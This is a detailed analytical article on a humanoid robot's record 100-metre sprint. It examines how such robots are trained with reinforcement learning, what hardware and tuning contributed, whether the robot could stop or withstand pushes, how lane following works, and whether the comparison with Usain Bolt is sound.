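Sales of entertainment robots can also help pay for useful parts. EYOU Robot, a Chinese maker of robot joints, sold 95,000 of them in China in 2025 and expects to sell more than a million in 2026. Its brand director, Gu Jinghai, told Sun and colleagues that most of the growth came from entertainment robots. But those robots use joints with planetary gears, while EYOU's joints for industrial robots use harmonic gears, so mass-producing joints for shows helps factories only to some extent.

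### Four disputed questions

The two sides agree on the time and largely agree that it took good engineering. They part on four questions:

1. What does the sprint show about running control? Defenders see a large advance in balance and fast correction, while Fern sees better hardware and the refinement of a known method.
2. What does it show about robustness, the ability to keep working when pushed, surprised, worn or placed in new conditions? Defenders stress how hard it is to stay upright at speed. Sceptics reply that the robot ran down an empty, marked lane and couldn't stop at the end.
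3. Is the comparison with human sprinters sound? Even Xinhua's commentary called the robot's run and Bolt's "hardly equivalent".
4. Does fast running lead to useful work? Guo expects a reliable body to come first and a capable brain later, whereas his critics doubt that faster running does much to bring either.

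## What the sprint shows about running control

X-Humanoid does not appear to have published a paper on how it trained Tiangong Ultra to sprint. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, two months after the Games, is the most detailed public account of such training. It describes how the robot maker Noetix and Tsinghua University taught a different humanoid to run 100 metres in 14 seconds. That robot is as tall as Tiangong Ultra but ran only about 60 per cent as fast, so the paper is a good guide to this kind of training but not proof of what X-Humanoid did.

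### How engineers train a robot to sprint

The Noetix policy receives 63 numbers fifty times a second. Seven are the command: a forward speed, a sideways speed, a rate of turn, and four numbers that label the skill (standing, turning on the spot, walking or running). The other 56 give the tilt and rotation of the torso, the position and speed of each of the 17 joints, and the policy's previous output. The policy uses the last ten sets of these numbers, which cover a fifth of a second.

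The policy outputs a target angle for each joint. A simple controller then turns the targets into torque, pushing harder the further a joint is from its target. At 7 metres per second, the robot covers 14 centimetres between sets of targets. The policy gets no camera images and no direct measurement of the robot's speed, so it must rely on the recent movements of the joints.

The engineers trained this policy on 32,768 simulated copies of the robot, spread over eight graphics cards. Each copy ran for up to 20 seconds at a time. After each batch of attempts, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, slightly raised the probability of actions that had worked better than expected. It also limited how much the policy could change at once, because a large change can ruin a working gait. The team repeated this 10,000 times, which took about 15 hours.

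The reward determines what counts as "better". The largest part was for matching the commanded speed, with smaller parts for running in the right direction and for forward speed itself. The policy lost reward when the robot's feet slid, its joints neared their limits, its movements were jerky or its motors used a lot of power. The engineers trained the policy on commanded speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second.

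A policy rewarded only for speed can end up with flailing arms and a rigid torso. To avoid this, the Noetix team adapted 268 seconds of human motion-capture recordings to the robot's proportions and used them as a style guide. A second network, called a discriminator, learned to tell the recordings from the robot's movements, and the policy earned extra reward when its movements resembled the recordings. This style reward made up 20 per cent of the weighting, and the speed target and the penalties made up the rest.

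The team used a separate discriminator for each of the four skills. When they tried a single shared one, the robot barely turned on the spot. It rotated at 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6, and kept both feet on the ground 97 per cent of the time. The shared discriminator checked only whether a movement looked like something in the recordings, some of which include people standing still.

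A human running style can also be wrong for a robot. X-Humanoid's engineers designed the gait of their smaller robot, Omni, around a human arm swing, Han Gang said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). Training gradually replaced the swing with the hands-near-the-face posture that made the robot famous.

Like the Tokyo team, Huang and colleagues randomised their simulation, changing the torso's weight by up to 5 kilograms in either direction and its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. They also varied the friction and the motors, delayed the motors' response by up to 20 milliseconds, and shoved the robots every 5 to 10 seconds. Some of the simulated ground was rough, wavy or gently sloping. The engineers then copied the finished policy to the physical robot and ran it without further training.

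### Why turning at speed needs a different reward

The paper's most original idea is about steering. Researchers usually teach a robot to turn by rewarding it for matching a commanded yaw rate, which is how fast its body rotates about the vertical axis. This works at walking pace but becomes counterproductive above about 4 metres per second.

The trouble is that the torso twists left and right to balance the legs as they swing past each other, and at high speed the twisting is fast and strong. A sensor in the torso measures the twist and the turn together. Suppose the command is to turn at 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) per second, while the torso twists back and forth at up to 2 radians per second. The sensor will then read between −1.65 and 2.35 on a robot that turns perfectly, and between −2 and 2 on one that runs straight. At any instant the two are hard to tell apart. The policy can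 get more reward by twisting less, which means running more slowly, or it can ignore the turn and lose very little reward. According to Huang and colleagues, policies do one or the other.

Their solution was to reward the direction in which the robot travels instead of the rotation of its torso. The formula is:

r = exp(−e ÷ σ²) − βe, where e = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and its intended direction. The team set σ, which controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, to 0.7, and β to 0.1. The reward is 1 for a robot exactly on course, 0.97 at 10 degrees off course, 0.75 at 30 degrees, 0.03 at 90 degrees and −0.18 in the opposite direction. The βe term matters mostly early in training, when many of the simulated robots are far off course. The exponential part is almost flat there, so without βe a small improvement would barely raise the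 reward.

Direction of travel is a better signal because a heavy body can't change course several times a second. The sideways pushes from the left and right feet largely cancel out over a full stride, leaving the actual turn. The team used the new reward only for commanded speeds above 2 metres per second and kept the yaw-rate reward for slower movement. The new reward is used only in training, so the robot still receives ordinary commands for forward speed and rate of turn when it runs.

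### Straight-line speed and cornering

A 60-kilogram version of the Noetix robot ran 100 metres on a standard athletics track in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. The team measured the distance with a tape and timed the run from video frames. This version was 10 kilograms lighter than the one in the team's other experiments but had the same motors.

The team tested cornering mostly in simulation. They commanded a speed of 6.5 metres per second and a turn rate of 0.35 radians per second, which in theory gives a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres (6.5 divided by 0.35). They also swapped parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Their own policy used an attention network, which can give some moments in the last fifth of a second more weight than others. The alternatives were LSTM and GRU, which are older kinds of network with a memory; HIM, an earlier design for walking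 robots; and a plain network that takes in the recent readings as one long list.

| Network | Steering reward | Speed at a 6.5 m/s command | Turning radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Direction of travel | About 6.5 m/s | 24.2 m |
| Attention | Yaw rate | About 6.5 m/s | 146.7 m |
| LSTM | Direction of travel | About 6.5 m/s | About 44 m |
| GRU | Direction of travel | About 6.5 m/s | About 53 m |
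| HIM | Direction of travel | About 6.5 m/s | Fell |
| Plain | Direction of travel | About 6.0 m/s | No figure given |

Five of the six policies ran at the commanded speed and would have scored equally in a straight-line test. In the turn, the best ran a circle of 24.2 metres, another ran one six times as wide, and a third fell over. For comparison, the bends on a standard 400-metre track have a radius of about 36.5 metres. A fast 100 metres is therefore little evidence that a robot can corner well.

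The policy with the new reward also learned to lean into the turn without being rewarded for it. The physical robot leaned too, by more than 25 degrees at 5.5 metres per second. But the team didn't report a turning radius for the physical robot, so the evidence for its cornering is weaker than for its sprint.

Tiangong Ultra has shown that it can run fast both in a straight line and around bends. It won the 400 metres at the Games in 38.15 seconds, an average of about 10.5 metres per second. Global Times reported that the three Lightning robots in that final took between 39.45 and 40.08 seconds. The winning time a year earlier was 88.03 seconds. *Push the Limit* says in its opening that published demonstrations contain no high-speed turning. That may be true of research papers, but robots were already turning at high speed. X-Humanoid tuned its software separately for cornering, so the evidence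 that Tiangong Ultra can take a bend comes from its 400-metre win, not its 100-metre record.

### What X-Humanoid changed

X-Humanoid's methods seem broadly similar. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) describes training a related robot, Tiangong 2.0 Pro, to walk while carrying boxes. The training used 4,096 simulated copies of the robot on a single graphics card, with the same learning algorithm and randomised physics, and the policy then ran on the real robot without further training. That policy runs 100 times a second, twice as often as the Noetix one. Nobody has said how often Tiangong Ultra's policy runs.

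A student team from Beihang University, working with X-Humanoid, used the Tien Kung-Lab training framework to prepare a 2026 Tiangong Ultra for a race. Unlike the Noetix engineers, they made adjustments on the robot after the simulation.

According to Humanoid Guide's *Lightning wins Beijing humanoid robot half-marathon in 50:26* (2026), Xu Zhiyuan, head of motion control at X-Humanoid, said that tens of thousands of virtual robots had practised running for a combined 27,300 hours before the April half marathon. That equals about three years of non-stop running.

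X-Humanoid arrived with three running policies for the 100 metres, all trained in simulation. One was well tested, and the other two were theoretically faster but less proven. According to Baptista, the robot used a different program in each of its three races, and the engineers kept adjusting the navigation and running controls between them. Robots of the same model also behaved differently, so a program that suited one was less certain to suit another. The 8.64-second time therefore came from choosing and adjusting a policy for one robot on one track, with a good deal of testing at night.

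X-Humanoid also made the robot's torso and waist lighter and improved its motors and range of movement, Guo told AsiaOne. He told Sun and colleagues that the joints had gained both torque and speed. A sprinting robot needs both because a motor has less torque available the faster it turns. Higher power puts more strain on the battery and circuit boards, and Guo said their reliability had become more important.

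The robot may have become heavier overall. Baptista gives its weight as 75 kilograms, while Beijing Municipal Government reported 55 kilograms in April 2025. Over the same period, its stated top speed rose from 12 kilometres per hour (3.3 metres per second) to more than 17 metres per second. If both weights were right at the time, the robot gained 20 kilograms while its torso and waist got lighter, and the extra weight is most likely in the legs, where the strongest motors are.

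Nobody has published a speed trace to confirm the 17 metres per second figure, but it is plausible. A robot that averages 11.57 metres per second from a standing start has to go much faster than that later in the race.

Baptista reports that Tiangong Ultra's heavy legs limited its early acceleration, and that it caught its rivals only because it could keep gaining speed beyond about 10 metres per second.

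The position of the weight in a robot's leg matters as much as the amount. The energy lost at each footstrike, which Ding described to Scientific American, depends on the weight of the shins and feet. A running foot stops on the ground at each step and then overtakes the body before landing again, so for part of every stride it moves faster than the robot. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so one kilogram of foot carries about 110 joules at 15 metres per second, four times as much as at 7.5. Some of that energy is lost at each landing, and the motors have to replace it.

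Keeping the shins and feet light also makes the leg easier to swing, because the torque needed to swing a weight from the hip rises with the square of its distance from the hip. A kilogram 80 centimetres down the leg takes 16 times as much torque as a kilogram 20 centimetres down. The published accounts don't include how Tiangong Ultra's weight is distributed within its legs.

### From Cassie to Tiangong Ultra

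The method is older than any of these robots. Hurst's team at Oregon State University developed Cassie with a 16-month, 1-million-dollar grant from the US defence research agency DARPA, according to ASME's *With the Help of AI, Bipedal Robot Learns to Run*. *Bipedal robot achieves Guinness World Record in 100 metres* (Lundeberg, 2022) reports that Cassie covered five kilometres outdoors in just over 53 minutes in 2021, which is about 1.6 metres per second, or a brisk walking pace for a person.

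Hurst believes it was the first time a two-legged robot had used reinforcement learning to control its own running gait outdoors. He told Scientific American that perhaps only six people in robotics understood what it meant, because until then they hadn't realised that reinforcement learning "could actually control a robot".

The team then turned from endurance to speed. New Atlas' *Bipedal Cassie sets Guinness World Record for robotic 100-meter sprint* describes how they gave Cassie a year's worth of simulated training in one week. Graduate student Devin Crowley specialised the final controller for the 100 metres, and on 11 May 2022 Cassie ran the distance in a record 24.73 seconds, or about 4 metres per second. It had to start from a standing position and return to one afterwards, which the Beijing rules did not require of Tiangong Ultra.

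Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a bipedal robot* notes that Cassie had run much faster in simulation. The team struggled to reproduce that speed in the real world because the simulation didn't model the robot accurately enough.

By 2022 the main steps were in place: practise in simulation, learn from reward, specialise for the race, and transfer the policy to the robot. For the next three years, the best-known racing robots were no faster than Cassie. Tiangong Ultra's stated top speed in April 2025 was below Cassie's average over 100 metres.

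Several makers' robots then became much faster within a few months. In February 2026 Zhejiang University and the Shanghai company JingShi Technology announced Bolt, a 75-kilogram humanoid that had reached 10 metres per second, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). On 17 August Unitree released a video of a new robot that it said could reach 12.66 metres per second. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reported that the company had spent a little over three months on it. Better parts, more money and a method that everybody could already use would explain these simultaneous gains well, while a secret discovery at X-Humanoid would not explain why its rivals also improved.

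### Was there a scientific advance?

Fern told Scientific American in April that the basic principles of walking robots had been around for a while, and that there was "no scientific advance in that aspect of the problem". He was talking about the half marathon, but he made a similar point about the August sprint, saying that such gains need no major technical breakthrough.

The Noetix paper is a fair test of Fern's claim because its methods are public. Most of its components are several years old. The learning algorithm dates from 2017, and randomised simulation from about the same time. Style discriminators appeared in 2021, and other researchers used one per skill for four-legged robots in 2022. The attention network is a simplified version of one from another 2026 paper. Huang and colleagues trace learned two-legged running back to a 2021 paper that Fern and Hurst co-wrote. Fern therefore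 has some stake in seeing today's robots as descendants of Cassie, but the references support him.

The new parts, which include the steering reward and several changes that keep the discriminators stable during fast running, greatly improved cornering. But in a straight line, even the plain network reached 6.0 metres per second, 92 per cent of the commanded speed, and the older networks with a memory reached the full commanded speed. Fern's claim is therefore well supported for the 100 metres. It would be too dismissive of running as a whole, because a robot that can't turn at speed can't run a 400 metres, and fixing that took a modest new idea.

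However, Tiangong Ultra ran far faster than any robot in the Noetix paper, and new problems may appear at those speeds. In the Noetix team's simulations, robots began to crouch and swing their arms wildly at higher speeds, where the team had no human recordings to guide them. X-Humanoid may have found a good solution. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain in *GaitSpan* that the models behind running demonstrations are often unavailable. Until X-Humanoid publishes its method, neither Fern nor anyone else outside the company can rule out a real advance, and other researchers can't build on the work.

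### Hardware, tuning and money

If the principles are mostly old, something else must explain the speed, and the best evidence that it is hardware again comes from Noetix. At the highest speed the team tested on the robot, the hip and knee joints reached about 99 per cent of their torque limits and the ankles about 90 per cent. When the engineers relaxed those limits in simulation, the simulated robot ran faster. They also used the same training system on a smaller humanoid, 1.36 metres tall with weaker motors, which took 22 seconds to run 100 metres instead of 14.

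Stronger motors still make a faster robot in a sprint, so Ding's remark that hardware is no longer the limit does not hold for sprinting. Ding was talking about a half marathon, where robots run well below their top speed and cooling had been the main obstacle. A robot that uses 99 per cent of its torque to run also has little left for recovering from a push.

Training matters too, as results on Unitree's widely used G1 show. *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of up to 3.3 metres per second, the Tokyo team's G1 averaged a little over 4 in its race, and *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6. The comparison is rough, because the robot in *Chasing Autonomy* was meant to steer around obstacles outdoors, not to run as fast as possible. Still, software had a large effect if it nearly doubled the speed of the same model of robot.

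*SPRINT* also shows how little human data a running controller can need. Its engineers used five recordings totalling 14 seconds, the fastest of a person running at 3.4 metres per second. They broke the movements down into repeating waves and trained a network to produce joint movements for any rhythm, including rhythms faster than those in the recordings. The running policy then only had to learn corrections to those movements.

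For Tiangong Ultra, the evidence on tuning is mixed. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reported that Tiangong robots from different teams ran 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the preliminaries. The 9.32 may be an error, since it matches Honor's time in a test before the Games. Times that close would suggest that the machine mattered more than the team, unless the teams also shared software.

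In the April half marathon, by contrast, many teams used the same base robot and got very different results, according to Humanoid Guide. A longer race gives a team more ways to go wrong. Running the 2026 control policies on the 2025 body would be the clearest comparison, but nobody seems to have published that test.

Computing is probably a small part of the cost. The Noetix policy has fewer than half a million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it in 15 hours on graphics cards sold for gaming PCs. Building strong robots, breaking them and repairing them costs more. X-Humanoid had backup machines ready at the Games. Fern's "investment" matters here because a team that can afford to break robots can test faster policies on them.

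Researchers who publish their methods have mostly worked on goals other than top speed. Lin and colleagues point out that a running policy may work only in a narrow range of speeds. They extend a walking policy to jogging and running, so that a single policy covers the whole range. Olkin and colleagues' robot ran hundreds of metres in real-world environments and used its sensors to avoid obstacles in outdoor tests. At 3.3 metres per second, it would have taken about 30 seconds to run the 100 metres in Beijing.

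## What the track did not test: stopping, surprises and new places

Tiangong Ultra's record run ended in a crash, as did those of several rivals in the final. Sparks flew from some of the robots, AP reported. Staff sprayed the machines on the ground with fire extinguishers and eventually carried almost all of the runners away on stretchers. In the opening-day heats, most of the sprinters had hit the padded wall and one had caught fire, according to Scientific American. Open's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* (2026) describes a sprinting robot that hit a safety barrier in training before the Games and appeared to fold in half.

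### Could the robot have stopped?

Whether the crashes count against the robots depends on how much room they had. At its stated top speed of 17 metres per second, Tiangong Ultra carries about 10.8 kilojoules of kinetic energy if it weighs 75 kilograms, as Baptista says, or 7.9 kilojoules if it weighs 55 kilograms, as Beijing's city government reported in 2025. At either weight, it would hit the ground with the same energy after falling nearly 15 metres, roughly from a fifth-floor window.

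A robot that brakes steadily needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Grip limits the deceleration, because a foot slides if braking requires a horizontal force greater than the load on the foot multiplied by the coefficient of friction. Over a whole stride, the load on the feet averages out to the robot's weight, so the average deceleration, measured in g (the acceleration due to gravity), can't be higher than the coefficient.

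A robot running at 17 metres per second needs about 18 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.8, a reasonable guess for rubber soles on a running track. Inami and colleagues trained their G1 in simulation with coefficients from 0.6 to 1.1, which give stopping distances from about 25 metres down to 13. Tiangong Ultra would have to brake at about 3 g to stop in 5 metres, and no ordinary sole grips nearly that well.

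Nobody has published the robot's speed at the finish line, so 17 metres per second may be too high. Even at 11.57 metres per second, its average for the whole race, it would need about 8.5 metres to stop when braking at 0.8 g.

The exact length of the run-off is also unpublished. Baptista calls it short, and Reuters' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) says that the organisers placed the mat "several metres after the finish line". The run-off was probably short because the track was small. The organisers laid the track over a speed-skating oval, and Inami and colleagues report that a lap in their lane was 387.3 metres long and that its bends had a radius of 26.49 metres. If the lane consisted of two half circles and two straights, each straight was about 110 metres long, which would leave only about 10 metres for the starting area and the run-off together in a 100-metre race. The robot also couldn't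 have continued into the bend at 17 metres per second, because that would take about 1.1 g of sideways grip.

So it is fair to reply that the venue left no room to brake. Many of the racers seemed to Zhuang to be unable to brake by themselves, but a human sprinter would probably have reached the mat too. The crash is therefore only weak evidence that Tiangong Ultra can't stop, though it doesn't show that the robot can. The teams also seem to have put speed first. When Xinhua asked why the sprinters ended their races by hitting the wall, Gao Dawei, an engineer on one of the Tiangong Ultra teams, said that they had accepted a compromise to get the most performance out of the machine.

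Guo told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. A lighter robot would put less strain on its joints and do less damage in a crash, but it would not stop in a shorter distance if grip is the limit. Posture is probably the harder problem. To brake at 0.8 g without toppling forwards, a robot has to land its feet ahead of its centre of mass, on average by about 80 centimetres for every metre of that centre's height. This means leaning back by nearly 40 degrees, which training only for sprinting does not cover.

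Tiangong Ultra must be able to stop from lower speeds, since the same model ran, carried and grasped things in the five-part event. The best hint about stopping from higher speeds is how the company's robots take bends. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told 新京报 that they lower their upper bodies in a bend, as motorcyclists do, and can hold more than 10 metres per second. On a bend like the one in Beijing, holding that speed takes a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g. If Tiangong Ultra could brake that hard, it would need about 38 metres to stop from 17 metres per second.

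The Tokyo team planned for much gentler braking. Their software lowered the G1's target speed by no more than 1 metre per second each second, so the robot would need almost 16 metres to stop from 5.6 metres per second, its speed limit for the 100 metres. At the same rate, Tiangong Ultra would need about 145 metres. The setting was cautious, and the G1 could have braked harder.

Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, told AsiaOne that a good top speed is no use if "all we do is end up in a heap of broken bones". A convincing test would give the robot about 40 metres of clear track beyond the finish line and require it to stop on its feet. The team would repeat the run many times and publish every stopping distance. Guinness required Cassie to return to a standing position in 2022, but stopping from 4 metres per second takes only about a metre when braking at 0.8 g.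 For work around people, the robot should also have to stop on a signal that its makers can't predict, because a person can step into its path without warning.

### Pushes at speed

A robot that works near people also has to cope with knocks. Nobody has published a test in which someone pushes Tiangong Ultra while it sprints, so the best guide is again the Noetix robot, and only in simulation. Huang and colleagues suddenly changed the simulated robot's speed by 1 metre per second, either backwards or to the side, in 50 trials of each. For a 70-kilogram robot, this is like a shove of 350 newtons lasting a fifth of a second, which is about the force needed to hold up a 36-kilogram weight.

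The robot recovered from every push at 1 and 5.5 metres per second. At 6.5 metres per second, 18 per cent faster, it fell about a third of the time, recovering from 56 per cent of the backward pushes and 72 per cent of the sideways ones. With 50 trials of each, the drop from 100 per cent is too large to be chance, though the difference between backward and sideways pushes could be.

Huang and colleagues put this down to the lack of spare torque at top speed. That is plausible, but they had trained the policy only on commanded speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second and tested the pushes at 6.5, so the lack of training at that speed could also be a cause. Repeating the pushes with the simulated torque limits relaxed would help to separate the two explanations, because the robot should recover more often if torque is to blame.

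Either explanation would be a reason for caution about Tiangong Ultra. Its motors are stronger than Noetix's, but a team that wants a record has good reason to use all the torque available. A sprint down an empty lane can't show how much torque is left in reserve, because a robot that would fall at the slightest knock can run the same time as one that would stay upright.

The published description of Tiangong Ultra is much more flattering. According to IT之家's *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金* (2026), the robot moves steadily over slopes, stairs, grass, gravel and sand, and stays stable when something hits it. The description gives no speed or test results. It may well be true at walking pace, but the Noetix simulations, in which the robot also recovered from every push at walking pace, show that this would be little evidence of stability in a sprint.

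### What the best time leaves out

The 8.64 seconds was the best result of a week in which robots fell and crashed in testing between races, so the teams needed backup machines. On the morning of the final, a promising new program failed on the competition track. Guo told Baptista he was uneasy before the race and relaxed only when the robot had started smoothly and "got past 50 metres".

His nervousness is informative because he had seen the failed runs, which the public hasn't. A record is the best of many attempts, but how often the machine fails matters more for most jobs. Three rounds of racing are too few to measure that. An engineer would need to watch about 300 runs in a row without a fall to be 95 per cent confident that a robot falls in fewer than one run in a hundred.

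X-Humanoid doesn't pretend otherwise. Guo told 新京报 that turning high performance into reliability needed more work.

Some evidence from the Games does favour the robot. Beijing Youth Daily reported that a Tiangong Ultra ran 9.32 seconds within two hours of the 9.39-second heat. This supports Global Times's figure of 9.32, which had looked like a possible mix-up with Honor's test. If the same robot ran both times, it was racing again within two hours of hitting a padded wall. But several teams used the model, so it may have been a different machine.

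The strongest evidence that the robot is robust comes from the 1,500 metres, which Tiangong Ultra won in 2 minutes and 21.64 seconds. It averaged about 10.6 metres per second through several bends. The 100 metres is weaker evidence because a sprint of under nine seconds gives heat and wear very little time to build up.

Heat is also a problem for X-Humanoid. Han Gang told Global Times that swinging the arms quickly can overheat the smaller Omni's shoulder joints and leave it unable to last a full 400 metres. In a half marathon, he said, the concern is the hips.

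### What it takes to follow a lane

When a program works at a test site but fails on the competition track, the problem may be the robot's vision rather than its legs. X-Humanoid has not explained in detail how Tiangong Ultra sees where it is going, and its system may be quite different from the one on the Tokyo team's G1. But Inami and colleagues describe the G1's system closely enough to show how much work goes into following painted lines.

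The G1 looks for the lane lines with a camera on its head, which takes 15 pictures a second. The team borrowed a lane detector from research on self-driving cars and retrained it on 3,000 pictures of 30 outdoor stadiums, taken by a person running with an action camera. The detector still made many mistakes on indoor scenes, so the team built a virtual copy of the Beijing track from its dimensions and added 300 artificial pictures of it to the training set. They also rehearsed the whole system on this copy before travelling.

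As the G1 ran, its head rocked from side to side by 2 to 3.3 degrees around its intended angle, enough to make the lane lines appear to swing. The software therefore uses motion sensors to work out how far each picture is tilted, and straightens it before looking for lanes.

The detector can also miss a line, or another robot can get in the way. To fill such gaps, the software marks the detected lines on a map of the ground and combines several pictures. This requires odometry, an estimate of how far the robot has moved between pictures. The G1's built-in odometry was useless for running. Its position estimate advanced at only about 1 metre per second, apparently because the software still treated a foot as being on the ground after it had lifted off. The team wrote a replacement that measures movement from the leg on the ground and uses the motion sensors when both feet are in the air. On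 a 400-metre practice lap, it measured 377 metres, which was accurate enough. The robot then steers towards a point on its path 6 metres ahead.

Finally, the robot must not overheat. In early tests, its protective software shut off the motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. Inami and colleagues fitted metal plates to carry heat away, trained the policy to use less torque at the hips, and added a limiter that slows the robot when the electronics driving any motor reach 120 °C. The motors cut out at 130 °C.

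| Race | Speed limit | Time | Highest temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, first round | 4 m/s, then 5 m/s on the last straight | 1 min 55.93 s | 106 °C | 10th of 44 |
| 400 m, semifinal | Not recorded | None | Not recorded | Fell after about 5 s |
| 1,500 m | 4 m/s | 7 min 43.89 s | 119 °C | 7th of 35 |
| 100 m | 5.6 m/s | 24.3 s | 123 °C | 13th of 74 |

In the 100 metres, the limiter began to slow the robot about 22 seconds after the start command, just before the finish. In the 1,500 metres, the temperature peaked one degree below the limiter's threshold.

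The fall in the 400-metre semifinal is the most instructive result. Lane detection looked wrong when the team switched the system on, but they had no time to fix it. The robot ran diagonally to the right across its lane and fell. Because of a technical problem, there was no log of the run, so the team could not find the cause. They suspect that a fall in practice that morning had bent the camera mount and tilted the camera down. For the 100 metres, two days later, they added a correction for the camera's tilt.

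If they are right, a bent bracket was enough to send the robot off course, even though its legs could still run and the lane hadn't changed. Inami and colleagues also report that the detector found at least four lane lines in every recorded picture, but those pictures cover only the three races with logs, which don't include the one that went wrong.

Only seven of the 35 entrants finished the 1,500 metres, and the G1 came seventh. Inami and colleagues don't say what happened to the other 28. Some may have run out of time rather than fallen, since Wang Haihua said that the organisers had cut the time limits sharply. Still, only 20 per cent finished on a flat, marked, indoor track, so the winning time alone gives too favourable a picture of how the entrants did.

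### Lanes, tennis balls and open ground

Speaking to Scientific American about the half marathon in April, Fern called what these robots do specialized autonomy and compared it with early self-driving cars that could follow a lane without help from the driver. He accepted that the robots met "the definition of autonomy for that particular task". The comparison is almost literal for the Tokyo team's G1, which found its way with a lane detector originally trained on pictures of roads.

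Lane following takes skill, as the semifinal showed, but it is only a small part of what a driver or pedestrian does. The robot doesn't have to choose where to go or identify unfamiliar objects. In a race with empty lanes on both sides, it rarely has to react to anyone else.

The rules of the Games also suggest that obstacles are difficult for autonomous robots. According to Wang Haihua, the organisers required full autonomy in every track race except the two obstacle races, over 100 and 400 metres. They may have made the exception simply to get enough finishers, but even that would suggest they did not expect many robots to get round obstacles unaided.

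Fern told Zhuang that a robot that played tennis against a person was more impressive than the sprinter because it had to deal with something unpredictable. It had to track a fast ball, decide where to move, coordinate its body and time the shot. A sprint policy also corrects itself many times a second, but it does so to follow a plan that its makers fixed before the race, while a tennis robot has to keep changing its plan in response to its opponent.

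Scientific American wrote that the tennis robot had shown "an ability to adapt in a real-world setting", which is too generous. A tennis court is flat, marked and always the same size. Only the opponent and the ball are unpredictable, and engineers can train a robot for those too. Nobody seems to have published how many shots the robot returned, so it is hard to tell how well it played. Fern's ranking is still right about the kind of skill involved, which the Games included to some extent, though not in the 100 metres.

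Deepak Pathak, who co-founded the robotics company Skild AI, made a similar point about his own company's machine. He showed a video of a Skild robot skipping along a pavement and said that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything" (Fortune, 2025). He said that a person who climbs stairs or picks up a bottle keeps using vision to correct the movement. X-Humanoid's Omni robot climbed stairs to the 17th floor in an internal test, but a different robot set the record.

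Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told AsiaOne that extra speed would impress her less than a running robot that changes direction, or decides not to run into something and slows down. "We haven't seen this yet," she said. But in March, five months before the Games, Olkin and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology reported that a G1 had avoided obstacles while running outdoors, though at lower speeds.

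The team split the job into layers. One part of the system senses the surroundings, another plans a way past the obstacles, and the planner sends a speed and direction to the running policy. This works only if the robot runs at the commanded speed, so they made that a main aim of the training. They took a single stride from a recording of a person running and used it to calculate a set of strides for speeds from 1.2 to 3.6 metres per second. The policy learned from the whole set so it could change speed on command instead of replaying one movement.

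In the 1,500 metres, the Tokyo team's G1 had software that commanded 4 metres per second, but its official time works out to an average of only 3.23. On a track, this shortfall just makes the robot finish later. But a planner trying to steer the robot behind a moving bicycle would wrongly predict where the robot was going to be.

The highest speed that Olkin and colleagues report is 3.3 metres per second, less than a third of Tiangong Ultra's average in the final. Part of the reason for the gap is that a faster robot has to see obstacles from farther away to stop in time. The minimum distance is vt + v² ÷ 2a, where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, in which a camera like the Tokyo team's takes three pictures, and braking at 0.8 g.

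| Speed | Distance covered while reacting | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 m/s (outdoor G1, top speed) | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
| 5.6 m/s (Tokyo G1, speed limit in the 100 m) | 1.1 m | 2.0 m | 3.1 m |
| 11.57 m/s (Tiangong Ultra, average in the final) | 2.3 m | 8.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 17 m/s (Tiangong Ultra, stated top speed) | 3.4 m | 18.4 m | 21.8 m |

These are best cases, because they assume the robot recognises the obstacle at once and brakes as hard as its grip allows. The Tokyo team's system mapped lane lines only up to 18 metres ahead. A robot running at 17 metres per second with the same range would hit a stationary obstacle even if it reacted as quickly as the table assumes. At 3.3 metres per second, a robot needs less than a metre and a half of visibility to stop in time, so its makers can work on recognising obstacles and choosing a route before they have solved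 emergency braking.

Unfamiliar places are harder for a faster robot, which needs better vision, quicker decisions and stronger braking to be as safe as a slow one. The sprint required very little of any of these. In a crowded market, a robot would move at walking pace, so Tiangong Ultra's top speed would be of no direct use.

Tang Jian works for the company that set the record, but his view of what is difficult is close to Fern's. He told 新京报 that engineers are making steady progress on load, stability, reliability and efficiency. But he said nobody yet knows when they will solve generalisation, the ability to cope with tasks and places a robot hasn't met before. Later in the same interview, he said a major advance in generalisation was certain within three years.

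## Whether the comparison with Usain Bolt is sound

Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres 0.94 seconds faster than Bolt. The two times can be compared directly because both were measured from the starting signal and the robot's was not adjusted. 新京报 confirmed during the second Games that the 0.8 multiplier no longer applied. But the two runs had very little in common apart from the distance, and the difference in times is a poor guide to where the robot was better and where it was worse.

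### The start

In Berlin, Bolt reacted 0.146 seconds after the gun and pushed off from starting blocks, while Tiangong Ultra starts standing upright. In its 9.39-second heat, the robot stood still for almost a second, apparently because it had failed to register the signal, according to AsiaOne.

新京报 explained that robots at the Games generally start when an operator hears the gun and sends them a command to run, so a false start is the operator's fault. The newspaper's expert was Han Gang of X-Humanoid, so Tiangong Ultra almost certainly started this way too, as the Tokyo team's G1 did. Han said that the robot's control network also takes some time to get it running after the command, and that engineers try to shorten this time through training. An autonomous robot's official time therefore includes a person's reaction time, and nobody has published how much of the starting delay came from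 the operator.

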